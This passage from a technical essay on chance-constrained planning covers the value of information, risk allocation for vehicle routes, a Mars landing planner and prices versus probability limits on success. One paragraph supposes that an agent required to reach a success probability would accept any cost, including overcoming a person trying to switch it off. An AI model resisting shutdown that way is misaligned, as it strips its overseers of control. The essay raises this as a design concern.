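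LaValle also claimed that Jagannathan's utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. Linearity matters because information spreads probabilities out. Suppose a planner can do nothing about demand, and news will change its probability of success from 0.95 to either 1 or 0. The average probability remains 0.95, so a planner whose utility is proportional to the probability is indifferent to the news. If utility is the square root of the probability, the news lowers average utility from about 0.975 to 0.95, and the planner again prefers not to know. A chance constraint is even less linear, since it treats 0.949 as unacceptable and 0.951 as no better than 0.95.

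In *Response* (1987), Jagannathan offered a counterexample and said LaValle's claim rested on an incorrectly stated result. Robert Nau then reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

### What refusing information reveals

The debate in *Management Science* ended with that note, without agreement on Jagannathan's utility function. The following year, *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) argued that anyone who violates the independence condition of expected utility theory will sometimes refuse free information, which explains why the problem keeps returning. Under the independence condition, a person who prefers X to Y should also prefer a gamble between X and Z to one between Y and Z at the same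 odds.

In the supply example, let X be high demand that the planner meets at a cost of 10, Y be high demand that it fails to meet after spending 1, and Z be low demand that it meets at a cost of 1. A planner who knows that demand is high must choose X, because Y violates the constraint. Before learning the demand, the planner can satisfy the constraint at a cost of 1 by taking a gamble with a 0.95 chance of Z and a 0.05 chance of Y. Replacing Y with X would raise the average cost to 1.45, so the planner prefers the gamble with Y. It foresees that it would choose X if it learned that demand was high, so it declines to find out.

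Wakker's planner cannot commit beforehand to choosing Y. A planner with a total constraint does make that commitment, so it can safely accept the information.

Not everyone regards a violation of independence as a mistake. Wakker reports economist Maurice Allais's view that a person choosing before an uncertain event may care about the whole range of possible results, and that this concern can stop mattering after the event. An electricity regulator who cares about the overall rate of blackouts might reason the same way. Wakker also sets aside ordinary reasons to avoid information, such as fear or the effort of handling it, and concedes that his own argument could look circular. He is willing to have it read as a proposal about what a theory of rational choice should require.

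### The same problem in climate targets

Governments have discussed keeping global warming below 2°C, but no policy can guarantee this because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Economists therefore look for the cheapest policy that meets the target with a given probability. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014) accept Blau's result in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* and describe two consequences. Better climate science can have negative value, and it can show that no remaining policy meets the target.

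An existing remedy, cost-risk analysis, replaces the constraint with a price. The planner minimizes the cost of reducing emissions plus β times the probability of exceeding the target, so information can no longer have a negative value. But Neubersch and colleagues found that this planner may stop reducing emissions altogether after bad news. If it learns that staying below 2°C would cost more than β, it accepts the penalty, which does not grow with further warming. Similarly, if V is below 10, the priced agent in the supply example buys nothing when it learns that demand is high.

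They solve this by making the penalty grow with how far and for how long warming exceeds the target, so every tenth of a degree still matters after the planner has missed it. They set the size of the penalty so that, with no further learning, the best policy has a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C. In their model of the world economy, learning the climate's true response in 2015 instead of 2075 is worth between 0.15 and 0.66 percent of consumption every year, and can reduce the expected cost of cutting emissions by about a third.

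## Steering vehicles past obstacles: dividing up the permitted risk

The heating oil company could run short only once a month, but a vehicle can hit an obstacle at any moment of its trip. Wind or currents push it off course, its sensors locate it imprecisely, and the shortest route usually passes close to obstacles. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) simulated a route through an obstacle course that was planned without allowing for these errors, and found a 94 percent probability of a collision. The designer wants the route that uses the least fuel or time, subject to a limit on the probability of hitting anything along the way.

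### One limit for the whole route

Limiting the probability of a collision at each moment separately would be easier than limiting it over the whole route. Some current planners do this, including the one in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), which steers a robot among moving obstacles. But if the limit is 1 percent at each of 20 moments, the probability of a collision somewhere on the route can reach 20 percent, or about 18 percent if the moments are independent. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, therefore distinguish "stage-wise" constraints from a "mission-wide" one, which limits the risk that usually matters to someone who might lose an expensive vehicle.

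A limit on the probability of violating any of several conditions is a joint chance constraint. For a route with T moments, it is

P(clear at moment 1 and clear at moment 2 and … and clear at moment T) ≥ p.

This probability is hard to compute because the vehicle's errors at different moments are correlated. A gust that pushes it sideways now leaves it off course a second later. The planner would have to integrate a normal distribution over many dimensions, for which there is no formula, and repeat this for every route it considers. Wang and Gros give this as one of two main reasons why such problems are intractable. The other is that the set of permitted solutions is generally not convex. For example, a vehicle can pass a building on the left or the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the building, so a planner that improves a route by small steps can get stuck on the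 wrong side.

### Boole's inequality

Boole's inequality gets around the integral. The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

This is true however the failures depend on each other, because the sum counts every outcome with a failure at least once (an outcome with two failures counts twice). A planner with a 1 percent limit can therefore give each possible failure its own share of the risk. The whole route meets the limit as long as the shares add up to no more than 1 percent.

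Each share of the permitted risk applies to one wall at one moment, so the only random quantity is the vehicle's distance from that wall. If that distance is normally distributed, the calculation is the same as for the stock of heating oil, and the planned path must stay at least z standard deviations from the wall.

Suppose a vehicle passes one wall in a tight passage and another in an open one, and its position error has a standard deviation of 1 m at both. If the permitted risk is 0.5 percent at each wall, the vehicle needs a margin of 2.58 m at both. If the permitted risk is 0.9 percent in the tight passage and 0.1 percent in the open one, the margins are 2.37 m and 3.09 m. Both divisions meet the limit, but the second is better if the open passage has room to spare and each centimetre of margin in the tight one makes the vehicle swing wider.

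### Moving unused risk to where it is needed

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare this to a racing driver, who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where it shortens the path, and keeps away from it on the straight. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division automatically:

1. Give every constraint an equal share of the permitted failure probability.
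2. Work out the margins and find the cheapest route that respects them.
3. Find the constraints that do not bind, where the route stays further from the wall than it has to. Calculate the actual probability of failure there and lower the share part of the way towards it.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that do bind, which narrows their margins.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cost stops falling.

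In the example, suppose that the cheapest route through the open passage runs 3.09 m from the wall anyway, so the actual risk there is 0.1 percent. If each round moves half of the unused risk, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Share, tight passage | Margin, tight passage | Share, open passage | Margin required, open passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 2.58 m | 0.50% | 2.58 m |
| 2 | 0.70% | 2.46 m | 0.30% | 2.75 m |
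| 3 | 0.80% | 2.41 m | 0.20% | 2.88 m |
| 4 | 0.85% | 2.39 m | 0.15% | 2.97 m |
| Limit | 0.90% | 2.37 m | 0.10% | 3.09 m |

The cost never rises from one round to the next. Step 3 takes away only risk that the current route wasn't using, so that route remains available, and step 4 can only add new routes. Ono and Williams prove this in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (also 2008), but point out that the algorithm, which stops as soon as every constraint binds, isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-cost division.

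This can happen in the first round. Suppose each metre of margin costs 7.2 in the tight passage and 1 in the open one. Moving closer to either wall then lowers the cost, so both constraints bind and the algorithm stops at equal shares, with a cost of 21.1. The 0.9/0.1 division would cost 20.1. To find it, the planner has to compare how much a little more risk would lower the cost at each wall. A small increase in a share narrows the margin by that increase times σ/φ(z), where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and φ is the standard normal density. At the best division, σ/φ(z) times the cost per metre is the same at both walls.

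The missing guarantee seems to matter little in practice. Ono and Williams compared their algorithm on 237 random problems with a standard method that converges to the optimum if it runs long enough. After 300 rounds, the standard method still had a slightly higher average cost, and it had taken 26 seconds, compared with a third of a second for their algorithm.

The gain in the example is only 21 cm, but it grows with the number of moments. With 100 moments, an equal share is 0.01 percent and every margin is 3.72 m, even if the vehicle is close to danger only once. Giving that one moment 0.9 percent narrows its margin to 2.37 m. Ono and Williams tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay and should stay as low as possible, with at most a 5 percent chance of hitting the bottom in 20 time steps. An older method that spreads the risk evenly kept the vehicle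 99 m above the seafloor on average. Iterative risk allocation lowered this to 55 m and used much of the risk at the top of an underwater mountain.

Some constraints need no share of the permitted risk. A vehicle that passes to the left of a box only has to stay clear of the box's left side, and *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) shows that the planner can set the risk for the other sides to zero without extra optimization.

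### A planner for deadlines and obstacles

The 2014 planner by Ono and colleagues accepts more detailed instructions. A passenger in a small automated aircraft might ask to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, spend between 5 and 10 minutes over a scenic area on the way, and arrive within an hour. The passenger can set one limit on the probability of missing these goals and a much stricter one on the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

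The planner chooses a schedule, a side on which to pass each obstacle, a path, and a division of the risk. It searches through schedules and sides by branch and bound. For each partly completed set of choices, it calculates the lowest cost that any completion could have, and it discards the set if it has already found a cheaper full plan. Once the schedule and sides are fixed, choosing the path and the shares of the risk is a convex program. The planner optimizes them together, so it does not get stuck at equal shares. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, but adding waypoints increases it only a little.

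The planner can also assume that the vehicle will correct its course during the trip, which keeps the position error from growing. A large error could require a harder turn than the vehicle can make, so the planner reserves some of the permitted risk for that possibility.

Ono and colleagues compared several methods on 100 problems with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1 percent limit:

| Method | Probability of failure | Average cost | Computing time |
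|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized shares, with course corrections | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Optimized shares, without corrections | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Sampling, with 100 samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

Dividing the permitted risk into equal shares used only about a fiftieth of it and resulted in a cost 9 percent higher than optimized shares with corrections. Equal shares were also by far the quickest to compute, which could matter for a vehicle that must replan while moving.

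The sampling method had the lowest cost only because its paths exceeded the permitted risk. It draws 100 possible sets of disturbances and looks for the lowest-cost path that fails in at most 1 percent of them. Like Deo and Murthy's sampled transport plans, these paths looked safer in the sample than they were. More samples would help, but 300 took over an hour on one problem, and 1,000 needed more memory than the computer had.

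The researchers also tried a planner that incurs a fixed penalty for collisions. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from about 10 percent to 100 percent depending on where the obstacle was, because driving through the obstacle sometimes gave a lower total, even with the penalty, than avoiding it.

Two more realistic tests involved three flights of the small aircraft and a Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. The last column shows results for an earlier planner that ignores uncertainty.

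| Failure | Permitted | With the limit | Ignoring uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft misses its runway or airport | 10% | 9.1–9.2% | over 99% |
| Aircraft misses a sightseeing area | 10% | 7.7–8.6% | 60–81% |
| Aircraft enters a no-fly zone | 0.01% | about 0.003% | 23–37% |
| Spacecraft leaves its safe zone | 0.5% | 0.24% | 92% |
| Spacecraft misses a goal on the way | 0.5% | 0.29% | about 100% |

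Meeting the limits raised the cost of the flights by 11 to 14 percent and the spacecraft's fuel use by only 0.3 percent. Planning a flight took between one and seven minutes, which is acceptable before take-off but too slow to avoid a storm that changes direction.

### A limit becomes a budget

The spacecraft test also included a conventional approach path, which runs down the middle of the safe zone. Its probability of failure was below one in a million on both counts. The planner's path was more than 2,000 times as likely to fail, and it saved about 12 kg of fuel on a spacecraft weighing 16.5 tonnes.

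That is the correct answer to the problem the researchers set, but they chose the 0.5 percent limits. A space agency might well prefer to carry the 12 kg, because outside the safe zone the spacecraft's laser may no longer reach the reflector it navigates by, close to a station with people on board. A planner that minimizes cost will use the permitted failure probability for even a small saving, though a designer may expect the vehicle to stay far below the limit. The designer should therefore choose a limit that would still be acceptable if the vehicle failed about that often.

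It also helps to calculate the cost at several risk limits before choosing one. In another test by Ono and colleagues, a vehicle had to cross a room through a narrow gap or by a detour. With a 10 percent limit, it took the gap at a cost of 1.21. With a 1 percent limit, it took the detour at a cost of 3.64, and tightening the limit to 0.1 percent raised the cost only to 3.84. Anyone who would accept the cost at 1 percent should probably choose 0.1 percent instead, since the increase is so small.

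Spacecraft fuel can show the opposite pattern. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) plans routes for a spacecraft whose engine may stop unexpectedly. The fuel needed rises much faster once the required probability of success passes about 0.96. The fuel figures are for a trip without stoppages, so they understate what the spacecraft must carry to be able to recover from one.

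The choice of what to minimize matters here as well. A mission planner has to decide how much fuel to load before launch, and a tank that holds only the average requirement would often run dry. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (Oguri and Lantoine, 2026) therefore minimizes the amount of manoeuvring that will be enough in 99 percent of cases, including corrections on the way, and applies this method to a trip to the dwarf planet Ceres.

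### What happens between the checks

The 2014 planner checks for collisions only at fixed moments. On the obstacle course, Ono and colleagues noticed that a planned path appeared to cut across an obstacle between two consecutive checks, because the vehicle was outside the obstacle at both. The aircraft's checks are a minute apart, and at its top speed of 250 m/s it can fly 15 km between them.

The formula counts a plan as successful if the vehicle is clear of obstacles at every check, which is a proxy for being clear of them throughout. Cutting a corner between two checks saves fuel and adds nothing to the calculated risk, so a planner that minimizes fuel use will do it wherever it can. The reported failure rates leave out collisions between checks if they come from the same checks. Enlarging the obstacles or checking more often can reduce the problem, but more checks take more computing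 time and divide the permitted risk into smaller shares.

### Caution in the method and errors in the noise

Boole's inequality counts overlapping failures more than once, so the more the failures overlap, the more cautious the planner is than it needs to be. In the two-passage example with equal shares, the true risk is the full 1 percent if the vehicle can never hit both walls on the same trip, 0.9975 percent if the two collisions are independent, and 0.5 percent if each always comes with the other. With equal shares among n constraints that always fail together, the true risk is 1/n of the limit.

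Ono and colleagues argue that most real problems are close to the first two cases. On the obstacle course, the measured risk was at least about 95 percent of the limit, even when the limit was 0.001 percent. But with the no-fly zones it was about a quarter of the limit, probably because an aircraft that has strayed into a zone is often still there at the next check. Something similar may explain why the underwater vehicle's risk was 3.7 percent when the limit was 5 percent.

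This caution gives little protection against a wrong estimate of the noise. If the position error in the two passages has a standard deviation of 1.2 m instead of 1 m, the probability of a collision rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent under either division of the risk. As with the heating oil, the probability rises by a larger factor when the limit is stricter. The simulations that confirmed the planner's failure rates cannot detect such an error if they draw their disturbances from the distribution the planner assumed.

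The assumed distribution may also have the wrong shape, which could cause injuries when robot arms work beside people. In *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier planners for assuming normal errors. Their arm avoids obstacles of uncertain size, shape or position by using a bound that holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. For a flat wall, the bound gives the same multiple that Hillier suggested in 1966. In the two-passage example, a share of 0.5 percent would require a margin of 14.1 m instead of 2.58 m. Few robots have that much room, so the bound is most useful when the uncertainty is small compared with the space available.

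Protecting against a misjudged distribution also made it harder to limit the risk over the whole movement. Formally checking a plan of 15 steps took 3.8 seconds, but the arm replans six times a second. Meng and colleagues therefore use a fast simulation to choose the movement and formally check only the next step, with a separate limit for each obstacle. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier planner for robot arms that does limit the risk of the whole movement. It starts from a route that may break the limit and moves unused permitted risk to the points where the arm exceeds its share, but it assumes that all the errors are normally distributed.

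## Landing on Mars: when a required probability is the same as a price on success

A spacecraft landing on Mars has to steer itself. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the descent lasted only 7 minutes. For the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, operators managed part of the risk themselves. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold (91 percent for Spirit and 96 percent for Opportunity) and used the result to decide whether to correct its course.

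Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, developed a method that would let future spacecraft stay within such a limit without help from their operators. The method replaces the limit with a price on failure. If this substitution always works, a success-constrained agent may just be an agent with a price on failure that its designer has not written down.

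### Choosing where to land

In the simulated mission, a lander sets a rover down somewhere in a square two kilometres wide. The terrain comes from orbital images of East Margaritifer, a real site on Mars. A landing fails if the lander comes down on a steep slope or an obstacle such as a rock. The aim is to minimize the distance the rover must then drive to visit a required number of the nine scientific targets. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram had already studied a similar problem in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, for a rover concept planned for 2018.

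The lander corrects its course three times. The first correction can move the predicted landing point by up to 3 km, but can miss its aim by about 500 m (three standard deviations). The second can move it 20 m with an error of about 10 m, and the last can move it 6 m with an error of about 2 m. A policy must therefore specify where to aim at each stage, given where the lander is heading. The planner computes the whole policy beforehand and stores it as a table, so the lander only has to look up its next move.

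### From a limit to a penalty

The standard way to find such a policy is dynamic programming, which works backwards. The planner first records the cost of landing at each possible point. Then, for each point the lander might be heading for before the last correction, it finds the aim with the lowest average cost and records that average. It does the same for the second correction and then the first, each time using the averages just recorded. With a grid of one-metre squares, each stage has four million points.

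This works because the best choice at a point depends only on what can still happen from there. That is no longer true when the overall probability of failure is limited, because the risk the lander may take after a bad first correction also depends on the risk the policy takes after the other possible first corrections. Wang and Gros prove that dynamic programming can still find an exact solution, but each state has to include an entire function, which makes the computation far harder. They also show that the ordinary method can handle a penalty that rises linearly with the probability of failure, though perhaps no other kind.

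Ono and colleagues use a penalty of that kind. They first apply Boole's inequality to replace the probability of failing at any stage with the expected number of failures, which is at least as large. Their algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a penalty λ and add it to the cost of every failure.
2. Find the cheapest policy by ordinary dynamic programming.
3. Calculate that policy's risk of failure.
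4. If the risk is above the limit, try a higher λ. If it is below, try a lower one.

Raising λ never raises the risk, so the right penalty must lie between the highest λ whose policy exceeded the risk limit and the lowest λ whose policy met it. The algorithm narrows this interval with a standard root-finding method and returns the policy that met the limit. Before searching, it checks whether the policy with no penalty already meets the limit, and whether any policy can.

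In *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2022) avoid Boole's inequality by ending each run at its first failure. Each run then incurs the penalty λ at most once, so the average penalty is exactly λ times the probability of failure. They tune λ until the robot is as safe as they want, and leave the exact relation between λ and the limit on the probability of failure for later work.

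### What a safer landing costs

The Mars planner gave these results:

| Permitted failure probability | Penalty λ, in metres of driving | Failure probability of the policy | Average drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 910 | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

With the 1 percent limit, the lander aims near target D. With the stricter limits, it aims near target E, where the rover has further to drive but there are fewer obstacles. In 40 further tests with random targets, the algorithm took about three minutes and 16 rounds on average.

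The penalty λ determines how much extra driving the planner will add to reduce the chance of failure. At the 1 percent limit, it would add at most 7.25 m to the average drive to make a crash one percentage point less likely. This puts a strangely low value on a Mars rover, and the true value is probably even lower. The planner appears to assign a crash the penalty λ and no driving, so a crash also removes the 640 m or so that the rover would have driven. If so, the planner treats a crash as only about 85 m worse than a safe landing.

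Dividing each average in the last column by the probability of success gives the average drive of a rover that lands safely, which is 644.2 m, 644.9 m and 645.6 m. Making a crash about a hundred times rarer therefore adds less than a metre and a half to the average drive of a surviving rover. Most of the apparent saving in distance under the 1 percent limit comes from rovers that crash and never drive.

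A designer who had set a price on success instead, even one as low as a kilometre of driving, would have got a policy at least as safe as the safest in the table. This is a good argument for stating prices. But Ono and colleagues point out that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, and they regard the choice of a penalty as arbitrary. The thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity were limits of this kind. As with the heating oil, the designer can check either the price or the limit by computing the other.

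### Why a priced agent solves the constrained problem

Write C(π) for the average cost of a policy π and P(π) for its probability of success. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem combines the cost and the requirement that P(π) ≥ p into one expression:

L(π, λ) = C(π) + λ(p − P(π)).

For a fixed λ, the term λp is the same for every policy and can't affect the choice. Minimizing L is therefore the same as maximizing

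λP(π) − C(π),

which is what a priced agent with V = λ does.

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved that the result of this maximization always solves some constrained problem. Suppose that a priced agent picks the policy π*. Any other policy π scores no higher, so

V·P(π) − C(π) ≤ V·P(π*) − C(π*),

and therefore

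C(π) ≥ C(π*) + V(P(π) − P(π*)).

If π succeeds at least as often as π*, the last term is zero or more, and π costs at least as much as π*. So π* has the lowest cost of any policy that succeeds at least as often.

The proof doesn't require smooth curves or any assumption about what the policies are, so it also applies to a four-line table of ways to get a document to a court. There, the priced agent with V = 1000 chose to send three copies, with a success probability of 0.995, so no cheaper plan in the table is that reliable. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but he doesn't promise that it will find one. The designer chooses V, and the required probability is then whatever success probability the resulting plan has.

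### A plan that no price selects

A designer who starts from p needs the converse, that for every p there is a V that leads a priced agent to the right plan. This can fail. Suppose that there are three plans:

| Plan | Probability of success | Cost | Score at V = 10 | Score at V = 21.05 | Score at V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.80 | 1 | 7.0 | 15.8 | 31.0 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 4 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 32.0 |
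| Strong | 0.99 | 5 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 34.6 |

If the designer requires 0.90 and the agent may not randomize, the middle plan is the right choice, because it costs 4 and the strong plan costs 5. But the middle plan beats the basic one only if V is above 30, and it beats the strong one only if V is below about 11, so no price makes an agent choose it. As V rises past 21.05, an agent given a price on success switches directly from the basic plan to the strong one.

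*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the general condition for a price to exist. On a graph of the lowest possible cost against the probability of success, a point has a price if and only if some line touches the graph there and stays below it everywhere else. At a probability of 0.90, the middle plan costs 4, while the line from the basic plan to the strong one has a height of only 3.11. Any line through the middle plan therefore passes above either the basic plan or the strong one, so no price exists for the middle plan.

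For any λ, the minimum of the Lagrangian over all plans is a lower bound on the cost of meeting the requirement. The largest of these bounds is 3.11, at λ = 21.05. The lowest-cost single plan that meets the requirement has a cost of 4, so the duality gap is 0.89.

The same difficulty arose with the Mars planner. With a 0.1 percent limit, it returned a policy that fails only 0.016 percent of the time, because at a penalty λ of about 800 the best target changes from D to E and the risk drops from above the limit to far below it. There may be a policy in between that requires less driving but that no penalty selects. Everett's inequality also limits the driving such a policy could save to at most λ times the permitted risk that the returned policy leaves unused, which is 801 × 0.084 percent, or about 0.67 m.

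In the three-plan example, the same bound is 21.05 × 0.09 = 1.89, and the strong plan actually costs 1 more than the middle one. Ono and colleagues also tested the bound on 100 simplified landings where they could try every possible aim. The loss was always within the bound, and it was zero in 24 cases.

### Meeting a safety requirement by tossing a coin

An agent that may randomize can do better than the middle plan by choosing the strong plan with probability 10/19 and the basic plan otherwise. Its probability of success is then 0.80 + 0.19 × 10/19 = 0.90, as required, and its average cost is 1 + 4 × 10/19, or about 3.11. This equals the lower bound, so there is no longer a gap.

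This happens because a lottery's cost and success probability are weighted averages of those of its plans. On the graph, lotteries fill in the straight lines between plans, and the lower edge of the filled-in shape is convex. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, turned this into a method. They treat the probability of using each plan as an unknown and find the lowest-cost lottery by linear programming, which also gives the price. They comment that where randomizing is acceptable, the designer should have stated the problem that way from the beginning.

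The same reasoning covers agents that act over many steps. The standard model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy can be described by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. Its cost and its probability of success are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a linear program again finds the lowest-cost policy, and there is no duality gap. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, cite this property to justify training agents on the reward minus the cost multiplied by a price, a technique also used for the robots, discussed later, that are trained to succeed with little effort.

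Even without a gap, the price alone does not determine the policy. At V = 21.05, an agent given only the price is indifferent between the basic plan, the strong plan and every lottery over the two, so its probability of success could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. Only the constraint fixes the lottery's odds at 10/19.

It is less clear that a lottery is an acceptable way to be safe. A delivery company that makes thousands of trips could use the strong plan for ten vehicles in every nineteen, and 90 percent of its trips would succeed. A space agency with one lander tosses the coin only once. With probability 9/19, it then knowingly flies a mission with a 0.80 chance of success when the rule requires 0.90. The lottery meets the requirement only if the chance of success is calculated without knowing the result of the toss. In Charnes and Kirby's terms, it satisfies a total constraint but violates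 a conditional one.

Having the lander's software flip the coin out of sight would spare the operators the discomfort, but it wouldn't make the basic plan any safer. Ruling out lotteries adds 0.89 to the objective in the example and at most 0.67 m of driving on Mars. For a single mission, that increase is probably worth accepting.

### One price for each environment

In one fixed environment, though not in general, a success-constrained agent is nearly equivalent to a maximizer with a hidden V. If the agent may randomize, there is normally a price at which its behaviour is also optimal for a priced agent, so somebody watching it in that environment couldn't tell which of the two it was.

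But the price depends on the environment as well as the agent. Suppose the only options are to reach a success probability of 0.95 at a cost of 3 or to do nothing at no cost, and an obstacle then appears. The priced agent has V = 100.

| Cost of reaching 0.95 | Priced agent's score if it goes ahead | Priced agent | Success-constrained agent | Lowest V that would justify paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
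| 3 | 92 | pays | pays | 3.2 |
| 30 | 65 | pays | pays | 32 |
| 300 | −205 | gives up | pays | 316 |
| 30,000 | −29,905 | gives up | pays | 31,579 |

No single V reproduces the success-constrained agent's choices in every possible version of this table. For any V the designer proposes, a large enough obstacle makes the priced agent give up while the success-constrained agent still makes the effort to overcome it, so the price its choices imply for success has no upper limit.

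The two agents also differ when reliability costs less. If spending another 0.5 would raise the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99, the priced agent spends it, because its score rises by 100 × 0.04 − 0.5 = 3.5. The success-constrained agent has no reason to. So the inference fails in both directions. Beyond p, the success-constrained agent is more restrained than any priced agent that would have spent enough to reach p, but below p it accepts any cost, a kind of extreme behavior that a fixed price on success would have prevented. That could become dangerous if the obstacle is a person trying to switch the agent off, as discussed later in the cauldron example.

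The obvious fix is to cap the cost. With a cap of 50, the agent rejects a plan that costs 300. The designer then has to specify what the agent should do instead, such as stop, ask for instructions, or do the best it can for 50. A capped agent can also make bad trade-offs below the cap. If one plan reaches 0.94 at a cost of 3 and another reaches 0.95 at a cost of 49, the agent chooses the second. It accepts an extra cost of 46 for one percentage point, as if a success were worth 4,600.

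A designer who wants to rule that out has to limit the price. This would be easy in an algorithm like the Mars planner's, because the search could stop at a maximum λ and report that the requirement needs a higher one. The agent would then be a success-constrained agent where it can meet the requirement within that limit, and a priced agent where it can't.

### Planning when some failures are unavoidable

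Researchers in automated planning have faced the same choice in a different form. In their standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, the aim is to find the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest average cost, assuming that some policy reaches it with certainty. Many real tasks have dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. If every policy risks a dead end where costs accumulate forever, every policy has an infinite average cost and the model can't be used to rank them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) notes that even checking a problem for dead ends can be difficult.

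In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado describe a person who is at home at 11 a.m. and must reach the airport by 11 p.m. The person succeeds with probability 0.999 by leaving now, 0.998 by leaving in two hours, and 0 by staying at home.

One family of methods first maximizes the probability of success and only then minimizes cost. These methods differ in how they count the cost of failed runs. One counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal, as *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains. Another, introduced in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also counts the costs of a failed run up to the point where it can no longer succeed. In the airport example, both methods give the same plan, which is to leave at once.

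Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to this whole family. Their example is a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can swim, which is less dangerous the further upstream they walk first, or walk 10,000 m to a bridge and cross safely. A planner that puts the probability of success first always walks to the bridge, even if swimming after 5,000 m would be almost as safe. Freire and Delgado prove that such a planner may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

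A fixed penalty for giving up avoids this, since it works like the price of a priced agent. Freire and Delgado prove that if one of two policies in a given problem is more likely to succeed, a large enough penalty will rank it above the other. They also prove that for any given penalty, there is a problem in which the less reliable policy ranks higher. As in the result about obstacles, a price can reproduce a preference for reliability in any one problem, but no single price does so in all of them.

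Their own proposal, GUBS (goals with utility-based semantics), is to maximize the average of

u(cost) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(cost) if it doesn't.

The function u falls as cost rises but stays between fixed limits, say 0 and 1. Cost can therefore lower the score by at most 1, while success adds K. If K is at least 1, any run that succeeds beats any run that fails. These limits also mean that the planner can prefer a less reliable policy only if its probability of success is more than K/(K + 1) times that of the alternative. With K = 19, this fraction is 0.95, so the planner may give up at most 5 percent of the more reliable policy's probability of success to save cost. The designer can choose that figure without knowing anything about the problem.

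A GUBS agent maximizes expected utility, yet there is no limit on the cost it will accept for success either. With K = 19, doing nothing scores at most 1, while a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 scores at least 18 even if it costs 30,000. The priced agent therefore gives up at large obstacles because cost counts against it in full, however large, and not because it maximizes expected utility.

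The alternative closest to a success-constrained agent is α-MCMP, which Crispino, Freire and Delgado proposed in *α-MCMP*. It minimizes cost while requiring a fraction α of the highest achievable probability of success. According to Crispino and colleagues, GUBS and α-MCMP are the only known criteria that can guarantee any chosen fraction of that probability in every problem.

The case for GUBS is that it makes more sensible choices near the limit. Suppose one route always succeeds at a cost of 101 and another succeeds with probability 0.95 at a cost of 100. With α = 0.95, the lowest-cost permitted policy takes the certain route 95 percent of the time and otherwise gives up before setting out, even though it could always succeed. Its average cost is 95.95, compared with 100 for always taking the risky route. A GUBS agent with K = 20 and the exponential u that the researchers use takes the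 certain route every time.

The case for α-MCMP is mostly practical. A planner can solve it as a linear program, and the resulting policy depends only on the current state. The best GUBS policy also depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, as *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* acknowledges, so the planner has to treat the same state at different accumulated costs as separate states. GUBS also requires the designer to choose a utility function over costs, which a mission board would find harder to agree on than a probability. With α-MCMP, the designer can also forbid policies from giving up while success is still possible, at some extra cost.

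Setting the requirement as a fraction of the best achievable probability also has a drawback. If an obstacle cuts the best chance of success to 0.10, an agent with α = 0.95 will expend whatever effort is needed for a 0.095 chance. Under a fixed requirement of 0.95, the Mars planner would report that no policy qualifies, and someone could decide whether the mission was still worth flying.

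## Hedging an option: where the permitted failures fall

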